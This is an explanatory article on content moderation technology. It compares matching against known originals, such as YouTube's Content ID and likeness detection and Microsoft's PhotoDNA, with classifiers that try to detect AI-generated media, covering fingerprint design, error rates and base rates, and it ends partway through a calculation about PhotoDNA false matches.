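# Matching known originals and detecting synthetic media: why the first works where the second struggles

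## Two different questions: is this a copy, and did a machine make it?

Online services automatically check uploaded files in two different ways. Matching systems compare a new file with a stored collection of known originals. YouTube's Content ID finds copies of copyrighted video and music this way, and Microsoft's PhotoDNA finds copies of known child sexual abuse images. Synthetic media detectors examine a file by itself and estimate whether a generative AI model produced it.

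Matching has a better reputation than detection. Sexton (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction*, calls it the most tried and tested way of finding known content, though Sexton has a stake in it as chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that relies on matching in its work against abuse images. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, describe a well-documented weakness in detectors: those that score almost perfectly on images from familiar generators perform far worse when the generator changes.

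Suppose somebody uploads a photograph of a flooded street to a social network. A matching system, or matcher, computes a short code from the photograph, called a fingerprint or perceptual hash. It then searches a reference list of fingerprints of known originals for the same code or a close one. If it finds one, the match points to a particular entry on the list. If it finds none, the matcher yields no information about the photograph, whatever it shows. Sexton reduces the procedure to the question "is this number in the database".

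Engineers train a classifier on many photographs and many generated images. It then computes a score from the pixels of a new picture, say 0.93, for how likely the picture is to be generated, without checking a list of known originals. Singh and colleagues call this passive detection because it needs no cooperation from whoever made the image.

Answering one question does not answer the other. If fact-checkers listed a fake flood picture last week, a matcher will find this week's copies without judging how the picture was made. If the fake is new, the matcher will miss it and only the classifier might catch it. According to *Understanding CSAM detection*, the industry group Tech Coalition's account of a 2026 webinar with Microsoft, Google and Snap, matching cannot find an abuse image that nobody has yet confirmed and listed, so companies may also run classifiers.

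### From exact hashes to fingerprints

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, can reliably test whether two files are identical. It turns a file of any size into a short code, and two files with the same code are, for practical purposes, the same file. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, attributes this reliability to an "avalanche effect", in which changing a single pixel produces a code that bears no resemblance to the old one.

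That makes the function excellent for confirming that a download arrived intact and nearly useless for finding copies of pictures. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) gives the example of two photographs of the same person in which one hair has a slightly different shade. Nobody would notice, yet a cryptographic hash treats the two files as completely different. This can happen without bad faith, because a site that recompresses or resizes every upload also changes its bytes. C2PA, a standard for attaching signed records of origin to media files, faces the same problem. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) explains that the standard's cryptographic "hard binding" between record and file holds only if the bytes stay the same. C2PA therefore also allows "soft bindings", which can be fingerprints or watermarks (signals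 hidden in the content itself).

A fingerprint discards much of a picture's detail, so a small change to the picture usually leaves the fingerprint the same. In Ofcom's simplified example, the function converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it, and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It then writes a 1 or a 0 for each cell, depending on whether the cell's average brightness is above or below the average of all 25. The picture in the example becomes 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Changing one pixel shifts the average of its cell only slightly, so the digit flips only if the cell was already almost exactly on the dividing line.

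A matcher can compare two such codes by counting the places where they differ (the Hamming distance) and declaring a match if the count is no higher than a threshold. With a threshold of two, a picture is a match if its code differs from a listed one in at most two of the 25 places.

Fingerprints used in practice are more elaborate but follow the same idea. *MONET* (2026), which presents a large collection of images for training image generators, describes one called pHash. pHash shrinks the greyscale image to 32 by 32 pixels, rewrites it as a sum of wave patterns, and keeps only the 64 coarsest. It then records whether each is above or below their median, giving 64 bits. The dataset's makers used pHash to remove more than 21 million duplicate images. They also found groups of pictures with almost nothing in common whose pHash fingerprints differed by one bit: a bee, a bird, a motocross rider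 and a coffee mug, each a small object on a plain background.

These are false matches. They happen because a code designed to ignore small differences between two versions of one picture will also ignore some differences between two separate pictures. A matcher treats two images as copies if they look alike as a whole. Ofcom gives the example that two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

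Fingerprinting methods vary widely in how much editing they tolerate. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 21 image methods against a list of 98,985 product photographs, altering the listed originals in 35 ways and searching for each altered copy. Compression, resizing and changes of brightness or colour hardly affected most of the methods, but cropping affected some far more than others. When each image was cropped to the central 70% of its width and height, PDQ, a widely used fingerprint from Meta, never ranked the true original first. DINOv2-S, a general-purpose neural network for images, ranked it first 91% of the time, and SSCD, a network built for copy detection, 98%. PDQ also never ranked the original first after a 15-degree rotation. A claim that fingerprints "survive editing" therefore can't be assessed unless it specifies the fingerprint and the edit.

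### What a person can check after a flag

If the matcher flags the picture of the flooded street, it also supplies the list entry that the picture matched. When the service holds the original, a moderator can compare the two side by side and reject a false match, such as a bee matched to a coffee mug, in seconds. This check is weaker when the service receives only fingerprints from whoever runs the list, because it has no original to look at. Ofcom says one limitation of the technology is the need to trust lists that outsiders may be unable to scrutinise.

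When a classifier flags a picture, it gives a score but no original to compare the picture with. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes the equivalent problem for text, in which a teacher pastes an essay into a detector and reads "98% AI-generated". That figure might be a rescaled model score, a percentile within some reference collection, or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made, rather than the probability that a machine wrote the essay, which is how the teacher will naturally read it. Even a sound probability would concern only the source of the words. Concluding that the student used AI, and then that the student broke the rules, requires further evidence at each step.

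Schnell also shows that part of the difficulty would remain with a perfect classifier. Imagine that human and machine texts are equally common, and that the classifier knows exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text *x*: probability $P_H(x)$ for humans and $P_A(x)$ for machines. The best it can do is pick the likelier source every time. It will then be wrong whenever the less likely source was the real one, and its average error is

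$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \min\{P_H(x), P_A(x)\}$$

The sum measures the overlap between the two sources. If the overlap is 10%, no classifier can get its average error below 5%. Only a different kind of evidence, such as a longer text, a watermark or a signed record, can change that limit. The overlap for any real kind of writing or image has to be measured, and it may be very small in some settings. A matcher also has access to the original, which is extra evidence about the file being checked.

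The same difference affects testing. Kazempourradi and colleagues made their altered copies themselves, so they knew the right answer to every search. A laboratory can test a classifier the same way by generating its own fakes, but once the classifier is used on other people's files, the right answers are often unknown. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), the researchers could measure false accusations by running detectors on essays from before ChatGPT's release, but they could not estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed because they did not know which applicants had used AI.

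### The error rates

Matchers and synthetic-media detectors both have a threshold, the distance or score at which they flag a file. The target is a copy of something on the list for a matcher, and a machine-made file for a detector. A system's detection rate is the share of target files that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-target files that it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate is close to meaningless without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

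Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent file, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Singh and colleagues built a system that combines three image detectors. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on 2,000 pictures of faces, but on 80 screenshots they could not distinguish its performance from chance. Eighty images are too few to prove that it failed completely. The result on faces may also be misleading, because the real and generated faces differed in their JPEG compression and a detector could have scored well by picking up that difference.

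What a moderator most wants to know is how many of the flags are right, and none of these figures is enough to work that out. The missing ingredient is the base rate, the share of all examined files that are targets. With it one can calculate precision, the share of flagged files that are targets. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

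Precision changes with the base rate *b*, while AUC and similar measures do not. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces this finding to a 2015 analysis by Saito and Rehmsmeier. A system with a high AUC can therefore have low precision. At a base rate of 1%, Singh and colleagues calculated a precision of 0.13 for their combined system, which had an AUC of 0.99 on faces, and 0.57 for one of the single detectors.

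### A million uploads

If a service receives a million uploads, of which 100 are targets, a tool that detects 95% of targets will find 95 and miss five. Its usefulness also depends on how many of the other 999,900 files it wrongly flags.

| Targets in a million uploads | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
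| 100 | one in a million | 95 | about 1 | 99% |
| 400,000 | 1% | 380,000 | 6,000 | 98% |

At this base rate, a false-positive rate of 1% makes the tool useless for any automatic decision, because about 99 of every 100 flags are wrong. Cutting the rate a hundredfold still leaves roughly half the flags wrong. The flags become trustworthy only when the false-positive rate falls to one in a million. But when 40% of uploads are targets, 98% of the tool's flags are correct even with the original 1% rate.

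A flag multiplies the prior odds that a file is a target by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. Here that is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. Prior odds of two to three become about 63 to one, and prior odds of one to 9,999 become about one to 105.

Real services sit at both ends of this range. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which collects figures from companies that scan messages for child abuse, records that Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material, or fewer than three in a million. LinkedIn identified one image among more than 22 million from the EU. These figures leave out any abuse material the companies missed. If Microsoft had run the tool with the 1% false-positive rate over the same 9.6 billion items, it would have had about 96 million false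 flags and about 25,000 true ones.

Music streaming is very different. Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, estimated that 44% of its daily uploads, or about 75,000 songs, were AI-generated, according to Engadget's *Deezer says AI-made songs make up 44 percent of daily uploads*. By July 2026 the share had reached half, according to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. The 44% comes from Deezer's own detector, so using it as a base rate is somewhat circular, but a false-positive rate of 1% would barely change an estimate that high.

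The Commission's figures also allow a rough comparison of how precise the two methods are in practice. Human reviewers failed to confirm 10 of the 1,834 items that Google's hash matching flagged in 2024, or 0.54%. At Yubo, a social app, moderators took no action on 13% of the cases flagged by tools that look for new abuse material and grooming, neither of which can be matched against a list of known material. Matching would be expected to do better, but this is weak evidence that it does, because the two companies have different users and look for different things, and grooming is harder to judge than whether an image shows abuse. False-positive rates can't be calculated from these numbers because neither company reported how many items it had scanned.

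Matching also produces false matches, and longer lists produce more of them because a matcher compares each upload with every entry. If an innocent file has an average probability *p* of matching any one entry, and the list has *N* entries, the file will produce *N* × *p* false matches on average. Kazempourradi and colleagues set *p* at one in ten million. With their 98,985 entries, that means about one false match for every hundred innocent files, an error rate of the same order as that of the tool that produced 10,000 false flags in the worked example. With ten million entries, each innocent file would produce one false match on average.

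The calculation gives an average, and false matches may be concentrated in a few files, so the share of innocent files affected can be lower. The test was also hard, because a product catalogue contains many near-identical photographs, which caused most of the false matches. Still, at that setting the best method found only 75.5% of the altered copies, and PDQ found 49.5%. A discriminating fingerprint and a strict threshold give a matcher a very low false-positive rate, but the strict threshold also makes it miss more copies.

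### The thesis to test

There are three separate reasons to think that matching works where detecting synthetic media struggles. Any of them could turn out to be wrong or less important than it looks.

Matching relies on an original that somebody has already identified, so a person can in principle compare the two files. This looks like the strongest reason that matching works where detection struggles, though it holds only while the list of originals has the right entry and somebody trustworthy maintains it.

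Low base rates alone cannot explain why matchers work better than classifiers, because matchers face them too. At Microsoft the rate is below three in a million. The explanation holds only if a matcher can reach a false-positive rate of one in a million or better and a classifier cannot. It also assumes that classifiers work where targets are rare, which is untrue at Deezer. One reason to doubt that classifiers can reach such a low rate is distribution shift, a difference between the files a classifier was trained on and those it meets in use. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a text detector whose threshold gave a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark text. The rate was higher on real web pages, although the method may have overstated it somewhat by counting any genuine machine text among the control pages as an error. The false positives also clustered on particular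 sites, apparently because page templates triggered the detector, so some sites can have a high rate even when the average is low.

Adversaries can change generated content more freely than they can change a copy. Someone uploading a pirated film can distort it only so far, because it has to remain that film. Someone who wants a convincing picture of a flood can use any version that fools people, so they can generate another, crop it, or run it through a second model. There is some direct evidence that this difference affects the tools too. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) found that fingerprints computed by neural networks were generally more robust to attack than classification models. However, the researchers were developing such a fingerprint themselves, and both kinds of tool could still fail against a determined attacker.

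Each system's success also has to be judged against the question it is meant to answer. Kazempourradi and colleagues count a copy as detected only if the top search result is the true original and its score passes the threshold, which is a fair test of a matcher. By that standard, a matcher that misses a brand-new abuse image has made no error, because the image was not on any list, but the image is still on the service's servers. A classifier that catches the image does something no matcher could, yet it may well have a higher measured error rate because its task is harder and covers a wider range of files.

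## YouTube: matching files with Content ID and faces with likeness detection

YouTube runs two matching systems on new uploads. Content ID, launched in 2007, looks for copies of music, films and television programmes that their owners have registered. Likeness detection, which YouTube opened to most of its users in 2025 and 2026, looks for the faces of people who have enrolled. Unlike a Content ID match, a likeness match doesn't indicate copying, because a person's face can appear in a video that copies nothing.

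### From reference file to claim

A record label that wants to find its songs on YouTube delivers a reference file for each recording, with the title, the countries where it owns the rights, and a policy for matching videos. YouTube computes fingerprints from the reference files and compares new uploads with those fingerprints. The label can choose to block a matching video, leave it up and collect the advertising revenue, or leave it up and only track its viewing figures. The policy can vary by country, so a video may earn the label money in France but be blocked in Japan. When a match triggers a policy, YouTube calls the result a claim. According to YouTube's report on the second half of 2022, some uncertain matches go into a queue for manual review before they can become claims.

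A song usually carries two sets of rights, one in the composition and one in the recording. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step search based on a patent by Google employees. Content ID first looks for the same recording. If it finds none, it compares the melody to catch cover versions. One clip can receive several claims, for instance from a label and a music publisher.

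### How a match survives noise

YouTube has not published the algorithm it uses. Shazam identifies a song from a few seconds of sound, and the method Avery Wang published for it in 2003 shows how a matcher can recognise a recording despite traffic or conversation in the background.

Wang's method starts from a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It keeps only the peaks, the points stronger than everything around them. Noise adds some peaks and hides others, but many of the song's strongest peaks stay where they were. The method pairs each peak with a few that come shortly after it. Each pair becomes a code made of the two frequencies and the time between them, so the code is the same wherever in a video the song begins.

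The database stores each code with the song it came from and the time at which it occurs in that song. To identify an upload, the matcher looks up the upload's codes and subtracts one time from the other for every hit:

$$\text{offset} = t_{\text{reference}} - t_{\text{upload}}$$

If the soundtrack of a holiday video starts one minute into a song, codes at 3, 7 and 8 seconds in the video will occur at 63, 67 and 68 seconds in the song, an offset of 60 seconds each time. Codes that an unrelated song happens to share will have scattered offsets. The matcher counts the shared codes at the most common offset and reports a match if the count passes a threshold.

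This makes the method very tolerant of damage. If the song's part of the video should yield 1,000 codes and noise destroys 900, the remaining 100 still share one offset. An unrelated song might share 200 codes by chance, but if these scatter over 2,000 offsets, no single offset is likely to have more than two or three. A false match would need many codes to match by chance at the same offset.

Someone could evade this design by altering a song's pitch or speed. Shifting the pitch changes the frequencies in every code, and speeding up the sound changes the gaps as well. The codes then no longer match, although a listener still recognises the song.

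In 2007, Google engineers tested a music identification method similar to Content ID's. Based on those tests, Arnórsson and colleagues put the detection rate at about 90% for degraded ten-second clips and 99.7% for full tracks. Both figures apply only if the recording is on the reference list.

### What the dispute figures measure

Content ID produced 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which draws on YouTube's transparency report. Software made nearly all of them. In 2024, rightsholders made 0.31% of claims by hand, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the 2025 claims, or 0.51%. They won 67.42% of those disputes, down from 70% in 2024, and those who appealed after losing won 75%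 of the time.

The 0.51% figure measures disputes rather than false matches, so it can't be treated as a ceiling on Content ID's error rate. An uploader can win a dispute over a correct match if the copying was allowed. A film critic may be entitled to show a clip under fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, and a wedding videographer may have bought a licence for the song. A win doesn't necessarily show that the claim was wrong, because YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) also counts claims that lapse because the claimant did not answer within 30 days.

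Conversely, many uploaders with a good case may never dispute a claim. Uploaders won disputes over about 8.7 million claims in 2025, or 0.35% of the total. If every win reflected a wrong claim and every wrong claim was disputed, 0.35% of claims would be wrong. If only one in twenty wrong claims was disputed, the same number of wins would imply more than 170 million wrong claims, or about 7%. The transparency figures don't show how many wrong claims go undisputed.

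The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, thinks fear explains much of why so few creators dispute claims. It was responding to YouTube's first transparency report, on the first half of 2021, where YouTube cited the low dispute rate as evidence that errors were rare. Creators told EFF that they accepted claims they could have fought because a dispute can lead to a formal takedown request, then a copyright strike, and eventually the loss of the channel. One music reviewer accepted every claim and gave up most or all of the direct income from the videos. EFF's interviews show that some creators have this fear, but not how common it is.

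YouTube says its dispute process "provides real recourse". It reports that in the second half of 2023, uploaders disputed 0.97% of the claims that rightsholders made by hand and 0.42% of the automated ones. The gap is some evidence that automated claims are less often wrong, and better evidence than the raw dispute rate, because fear of losing a channel should discourage both kinds of dispute. But manual claims may also tend to concern short or altered excerpts, where fair use is easier to argue. Either way, the comparison doesn't give an error rate for automated claims.

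### Correct matches, wrong claims

Researchers can better estimate Content ID's error rate by uploading music whose legal status they already know. *Out of Tune?*, a conference abstract by Bechtold, Arnórsson and Peukert, reported that Content ID failed to flag 45% of the videos it should have flagged and flagged 45% of those it should have left alone. According to the team's preliminary draft, by Arnórsson and colleagues, they made 15,740 videos with a blank screen and a music soundtrack, and uploaded them privately so that nobody else could watch them.

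| Soundtrack | Videos | Should Content ID claim them? | Videos claimed | Claims naming the right work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial recordings under copyright | 4,000 | Yes | 54.7% | 97.9% |
| Freely licensed recordings of old classical pieces | 790 | No | 45.4% | 92.6% (composition only) |

When Content ID claimed a commercial recording, it almost always named the right one, but it left many unclaimed. Poor fingerprinting can explain only a little of this. Even at the 90% detection rate from the degraded clips, if every detected recording on the list led to a claim, missed detections would account for only about six of the 45 percentage points. The rest would come from recordings that were missing from the list or whose owners chose not to claim them.

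The difference between labels supports that reading. For a recording of average popularity, Content ID claimed about 90% of uploads when one of the three major labels had published it, and about 58% when an independent label had. The majors take part in Content ID directly, but many smaller labels have to go through a distributor that charges a fee or takes a share of the revenue, and some may decide it isn't worth the cost. The researchers could not see which recordings were on the list, so they cannot say how much each reason contributes.

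The classical sample had the opposite problem. The compositions were out of copyright, and the recordings carried Creative Commons licences that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID. Most claims identified the composition correctly, but all of them pointed to the wrong recording. For example, Content ID might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as a 2010 recording by somebody else.

A match between two performances is a false match, since neither is a copy of the other. Wang's method should rarely make this mistake, because two performers almost never keep exactly the same time. YouTube's matching may be looser than Wang's, perhaps to catch altered copies. Somebody may also have registered the free recording under another performer's name, in which case the match was correct and the error was in the list. The researchers saw only the labels on the claims, not the reference files,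 so they could not always tell which had happened.

Some of the errors clearly came from the list. One claimant appeared in 81 of the 417 claims on the classical sample, more than twice as many as any other. Its claims rested on wrong information about composers, such as a listing that credited Bartók, who died in 1945, with a piece by Haydn, who died in 1809. The researchers also tested twentieth-century compositions that were still under copyright in the European Union but no longer in the United States. Of the claims on these works, 49% applied in the United States anyway. The melody match could be accurate in these cases, because the error was in the territory the claimant had entered.

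A single bad entry in Content ID can lead to many wrongful claims. YouTube's report on 2022 describes a news channel that registered a broadcast containing NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's own. YouTube cites such errors as a reason for restricting access. In 2025, 7,626 rightsholders had access to Content ID and 4,454 used it, while 295,531 used the public web form to request removals. YouTube judged more than 6% of the web form requests to be likely false claims of ownership, more than ten times the rate for its other removal tools.

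Admitting more rightsholders would fill gaps in YouTube's list of originals, but it would probably also bring in more false entries unless YouTube checked ownership more carefully. Better fingerprinting wouldn't help with either problem. For music, at least, the advantage of having an original to compare with depends heavily on who may add originals and who checks them.

### Films that stayed up

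In 2025 the advertising research firm Adalytics reported more than 9,000 alleged copyright violations on YouTube, which together had over 250 million views. Maruccia's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes uploads of Netflix exclusives, live college football and full-length films that were still in cinemas. More than 200,000 people had watched an upload of Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch*.

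A film can stay online after Content ID has matched it, so that finding doesn't prove that matching failed, although it looks like a serious failure because major studios are exactly the companies that Content ID serves. YouTube's spokesperson, Jack Malon, replied that rightsholders allow about 90% of flagged videos to remain online and that Adalytics had ignored their decisions. He also called the study a marketing exercise. His objection about rightsholders' decisions is reasonable, but it seems unlikely that a studio would knowingly leave up a whole film that it was still selling tickets for. Only the claim records could show whether Content ID missed a particular video, and outsiders can't see them.

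YouTube concedes that Content ID misses copies, and its account of the second half of 2023 attributes this to very short excerpts and deliberate evasion. To evade matching, uploaders mirror the picture, put a frame around it, shift its colours, change its proportions, add light effects or alter the pitch of the sound. YouTube says it cannot simply loosen the matching to catch all of these, because the system would also match works that are merely similar.

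Rightsholders made 3,723,117 manual claims in the same six months, or 0.37% of all claims. YouTube provides manual claiming for copies that automatic matching has missed, so this number roughly measures how many misses somebody noticed and thought worth claiming. It excludes copies that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate could be much higher.

### Enrolling a face

Content ID can't detect a newly generated video of a well-known person giving a speech they never gave if the video copies no registered film or recording. Likeness detection avoids this problem by registering the person's face instead.

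To enrol, a creator submits a government identity document and a short selfie video. YouTube says on its help page that it makes a template of the face from the selfie video and images from the creator's own uploads. It searches each new upload once for enrolled faces and puts possible matches in a queue. The creator can request removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright request if the video reuses their footage, or leave the video up. Rijo (2026) notes in *Likeness detection* that the search does not cover videos uploaded before the creator enrolled.

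YouTube announced the project with the talent agency CAA in December 2024 and opened it in October 2025 to members of its Partner Program, who can earn money from their videos. In March 2026 it added a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists. It declined to say who was in the group, even when Axios asked about President Trump (*YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026). In April it added entertainers and their agencies, whether or not they had a YouTube channel, and in May it opened the tool to all creators aged 18 or over, though not in every country.

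There is very little evidence of how well likeness detection works. YouTube does not appear to have published a detection rate or a false-positive rate. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* quotes the company as saying the number of removals so far was "very small". That could mean that harmful fakes of enrolled people are rare, that people choose to leave most of them up, or that the tool misses many. YouTube acknowledges on its help page that the tool can miss altered videos and asks creators to report any they find.

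Matching a face is also less exact than matching a file. A Content ID fingerprint has to match one recording after some editing, while a face template has to match a person at any angle, in any light and with any expression, including in pictures made after they enrolled. Lookalikes and close relatives are an obvious source of false matches. As with any reference list, an innocent upload is also more likely to match an entry as more faces are added.

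### Whose face, and is it real?

Finding an enrolled face shows who seems to be in a video, but not whether the video is synthetic. YouTube warns creators that their queue may contain genuine footage, such as clips from their own videos that other channels have uploaded, and that it will not remove such clips under its privacy rules. The help page describes the search for a face but no test for whether the footage is synthetic.

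The difference began to matter more in August 2026. A match can now lead to a likeness claim that blocks a video completely, according to Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*. Uploaders can dispute a claim on four grounds, two of which allege different errors. One is that the person does not appear in the video, which alleges a false match. Another is that nobody altered the content or made it with AI, in which case the match may be correct but the claim is still wrong. The other two grounds are consent, and parody, satire or public interest. YouTube has not disclosed how many disputes succeed on any of these grounds.

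Enrolment makes authenticity easier to judge because it brings in somebody who may know the answer. A creator who sees a video of herself selling a diet pill knows whether she recorded the advertisement, which is information that no classifier has. A politician with thousands of hours of public appearances is a less dependable source, since he may not remember a particular remark. Somebody embarrassed by a genuine recording also has a motive to call it fake. If the uploader then insists that the recording is real and no original turns up, a reviewer has to judge the file on its own, much as a detector of synthetic media does.

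The tool also covers only people who have enrolled. It has no reference to match against a generated video of a private citizen who hasn't enrolled, a person who does not exist, or a flood that never happened.

YouTube is now extending the approach to voices. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reported in September that voice would be an additional layer to make matches more accurate. On 4 December YouTube began rolling out a tool that searches for AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices, according to its announcement, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026). The same announcement excludes fully AI-generated tracks from YouTube's music subscription payouts. Matching against enrolled voices cannot identify those tracks in general, because a generated song need not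 imitate any participating artist.

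## PhotoDNA and the lists of known abuse images

Like Content ID, PhotoDNA depends on a reference list, but the originals are illegal images of child sexual abuse, so very few people are allowed to see what the list contains. Errors also do more harm, because a person whose image is falsely matched can lose their account and be reported to the police, whereas a wrong Content ID claim may cost them advertising revenue.

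### How PhotoDNA began

In 2008 Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, worked with Microsoft to build a tool that could recognise abuse images catalogued by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), according to PRI (2017). American law requires online services to report apparent abuse material to NCMEC, a private non-profit organisation.

Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set four requirements for the tool that year, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026). It had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly classify no more than one image in 50 billion as abuse, and correctly classify at least 99%. It also had to avoid extracting or sharing anything identifiable from the image. Researchers have since used neural networks to partly reconstruct pictures from their PhotoDNA codes,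 which casts doubt on whether the tool meets this last requirement.

In an interview for SafeToNet Foundation's *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021), Farid agreed that the requirements were "set up to fail" and said that any one of them would have been impossible with the technology of the time, "and even today". This was probably a criticism of the requirements rather than of PhotoDNA, since Farid went on to say that they addressed the wrong problem, presumably that of recognising abuse in any image. In an essay for the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), Farid described matching known images as "more limited in scope" but feasible. Microsoft began using PhotoDNA on its own network in 2009, and most major online services later adopted it.

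### How a picture becomes 144 numbers

Microsoft has never published the full PhotoDNA algorithm. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieces together a likely version from papers by its creators and a Microsoft presentation. In this version, PhotoDNA converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, and divides it into 36 overlapping blocks of six by six pixels. It measures how the brightness changes from pixel to pixel, both across and down each block, and adds up the increases and decreases separately in each direction, which gives four sums per block. Each sum becomes a number from 0 to 255, so the 36 blocks yield 144 eight-bit numbers, or 1,152 bits.

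Two copies of a picture rarely produce exactly the same 144 numbers, so a matcher has to measure how far apart two codes are. The usual measure seems to be the Euclidean distance:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{144}(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

Microsoft has not disclosed the distance at which PhotoDNA declares a match. Steinebach suggests a threshold between 150 and 175, and later researchers have tested PhotoDNA at those values. Two codes that differed by 12.5 in each of the 144 places would have a distance of 150.

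Steinebach tested how much alteration PhotoDNA tolerates, using 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, each 400 pixels along its longer side. At a distance threshold of 150, PhotoDNA recognised about 99% of the copies after heavy JPEG compression or resizing. When he cut nine rows and nine columns of pixels from the top and left edges, it recognised 16%, and when he cut 19 of each, it recognised none. The same crop affects larger pictures less. In a second test on 40,000 photographs, mostly 640 pixels long, about 87% of the copies cropped by nine rows and nine columns stayed within a distance of 150.

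The basic design also doesn't align a picture before coding it, so mirroring or rotating the picture changes the code completely. Farid (2019) told the US Congress that in ten years the technology companies had "barely done anything to improve or expand this technology". In 2023 Microsoft announced a version that searches about 350 times faster and, it says, catches more flipped and rotated images.

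### Who adds images to the lists

There are several reference lists, and their contents overlap. Hotlines such as the IWF compute fingerprints, or hashes, of images they have identified as abuse material. They give the hashes to companies and police, who can then search for copies without storing or viewing the originals, as IWF's *All-time hash data* explains. Companies also add hashes to the lists. Google had contributed 2,643,419 to NCMEC's database by February 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Members of Lantern, a programme in which companies share warning signs of abuse, can also exchange hashes, according to NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms*.

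The total number of images on these lists is hard to determine. The IWF's list had passed one million unique image hashes by 2021. Steinebach mentions a published total of 29 million, but that figure mixes image and video fingerprints with cryptographic hashes. Adding up the lists would count many images more than once. Five million image fingerprints is a reasonable round number for calculations, but a particular service might search a much shorter or longer list.

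Access to these lists is much more restricted than access to Content ID, and trained analysts check many of the entries. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn told the European Commission that their analysts review items associated with the hash databases or check the quality of existing hashes. As with Content ID, a wrong entry could still flag every copy of an innocent picture. Companies' published error figures don't separate wrong entries from false matches.

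### What happens after a match

The companies that report to the European Commission all say that people review what their software flags, but people don't necessarily look at every match. The Commission's 2023 report describes reviewers at Google, LinkedIn, Meta and Microsoft auditing samples of the media that hash matching had flagged. For material that matched nothing on a list, Google said that a person reviewed every item before reporting it. Checking only samples of matches is a sensible use of reviewers' time if matches are nearly always right, and it spares reviewers from looking at more abuse than necessary. But it leaves some users relying on the accuracy of the fingerprint alone, at least until they appeal.

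The company then sends a report to NCMEC, which forwards it to the police in the relevant country. In 2022 NCMEC classed 49% of reports as "actionable", meaning they contained enough information to start an investigation. It classed the rest as "informational", either because they lacked that information or because the image was already circulating widely.

### One in 50 billion of what?

The Commission's 2023 report put PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion, "based on testing". Its 2025 report repeated the figure and cited Farid's testimony to Congress. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel object that the testimony neither explains nor justifies the method behind the figure. The same number appears in the 2008 requirements, so it may have started as a target rather than a measurement. Steinebach has similar doubts about a lower rate, less than one in a trillion, which he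 attributes to an NCMEC study. He suspects this figure combines test results with mathematical assumptions.

Few outsiders have been able to test PhotoDNA. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, tested six other fingerprinting methods on a million photographs but left out PhotoDNA because it is a controlled technology. Regulators still rely on matching. The British regulator Ofcom has extended its hash-matching rules to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. In July 2026 the Council of the EU announced that it would again let companies voluntarily scan for abuse material until April 2028, with an exception for certain end-to-end encrypted communications, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*.

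The claim is also ambiguous, because "one in 50 billion" could refer to comparisons between two images or to images checked against a whole list. Checking one upload against a list of five million entries takes five million comparisons, so the two readings differ by a factor of five million.

### Nearly 20 billion comparisons

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who work at the Belgian university KU Leuven, published the largest independent test of PhotoDNA's false matches at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They used leaked code to fingerprint 202,599 photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces, and they say that the results hold for the version of PhotoDNA now in use. At least 4,629 of the photographs were duplicates or near-duplicates of others. That left 197,970 distinct images, which form

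$$\frac{197{,}970 \times 197{,}969}{2} \approx 19.6\text{ billion}$$

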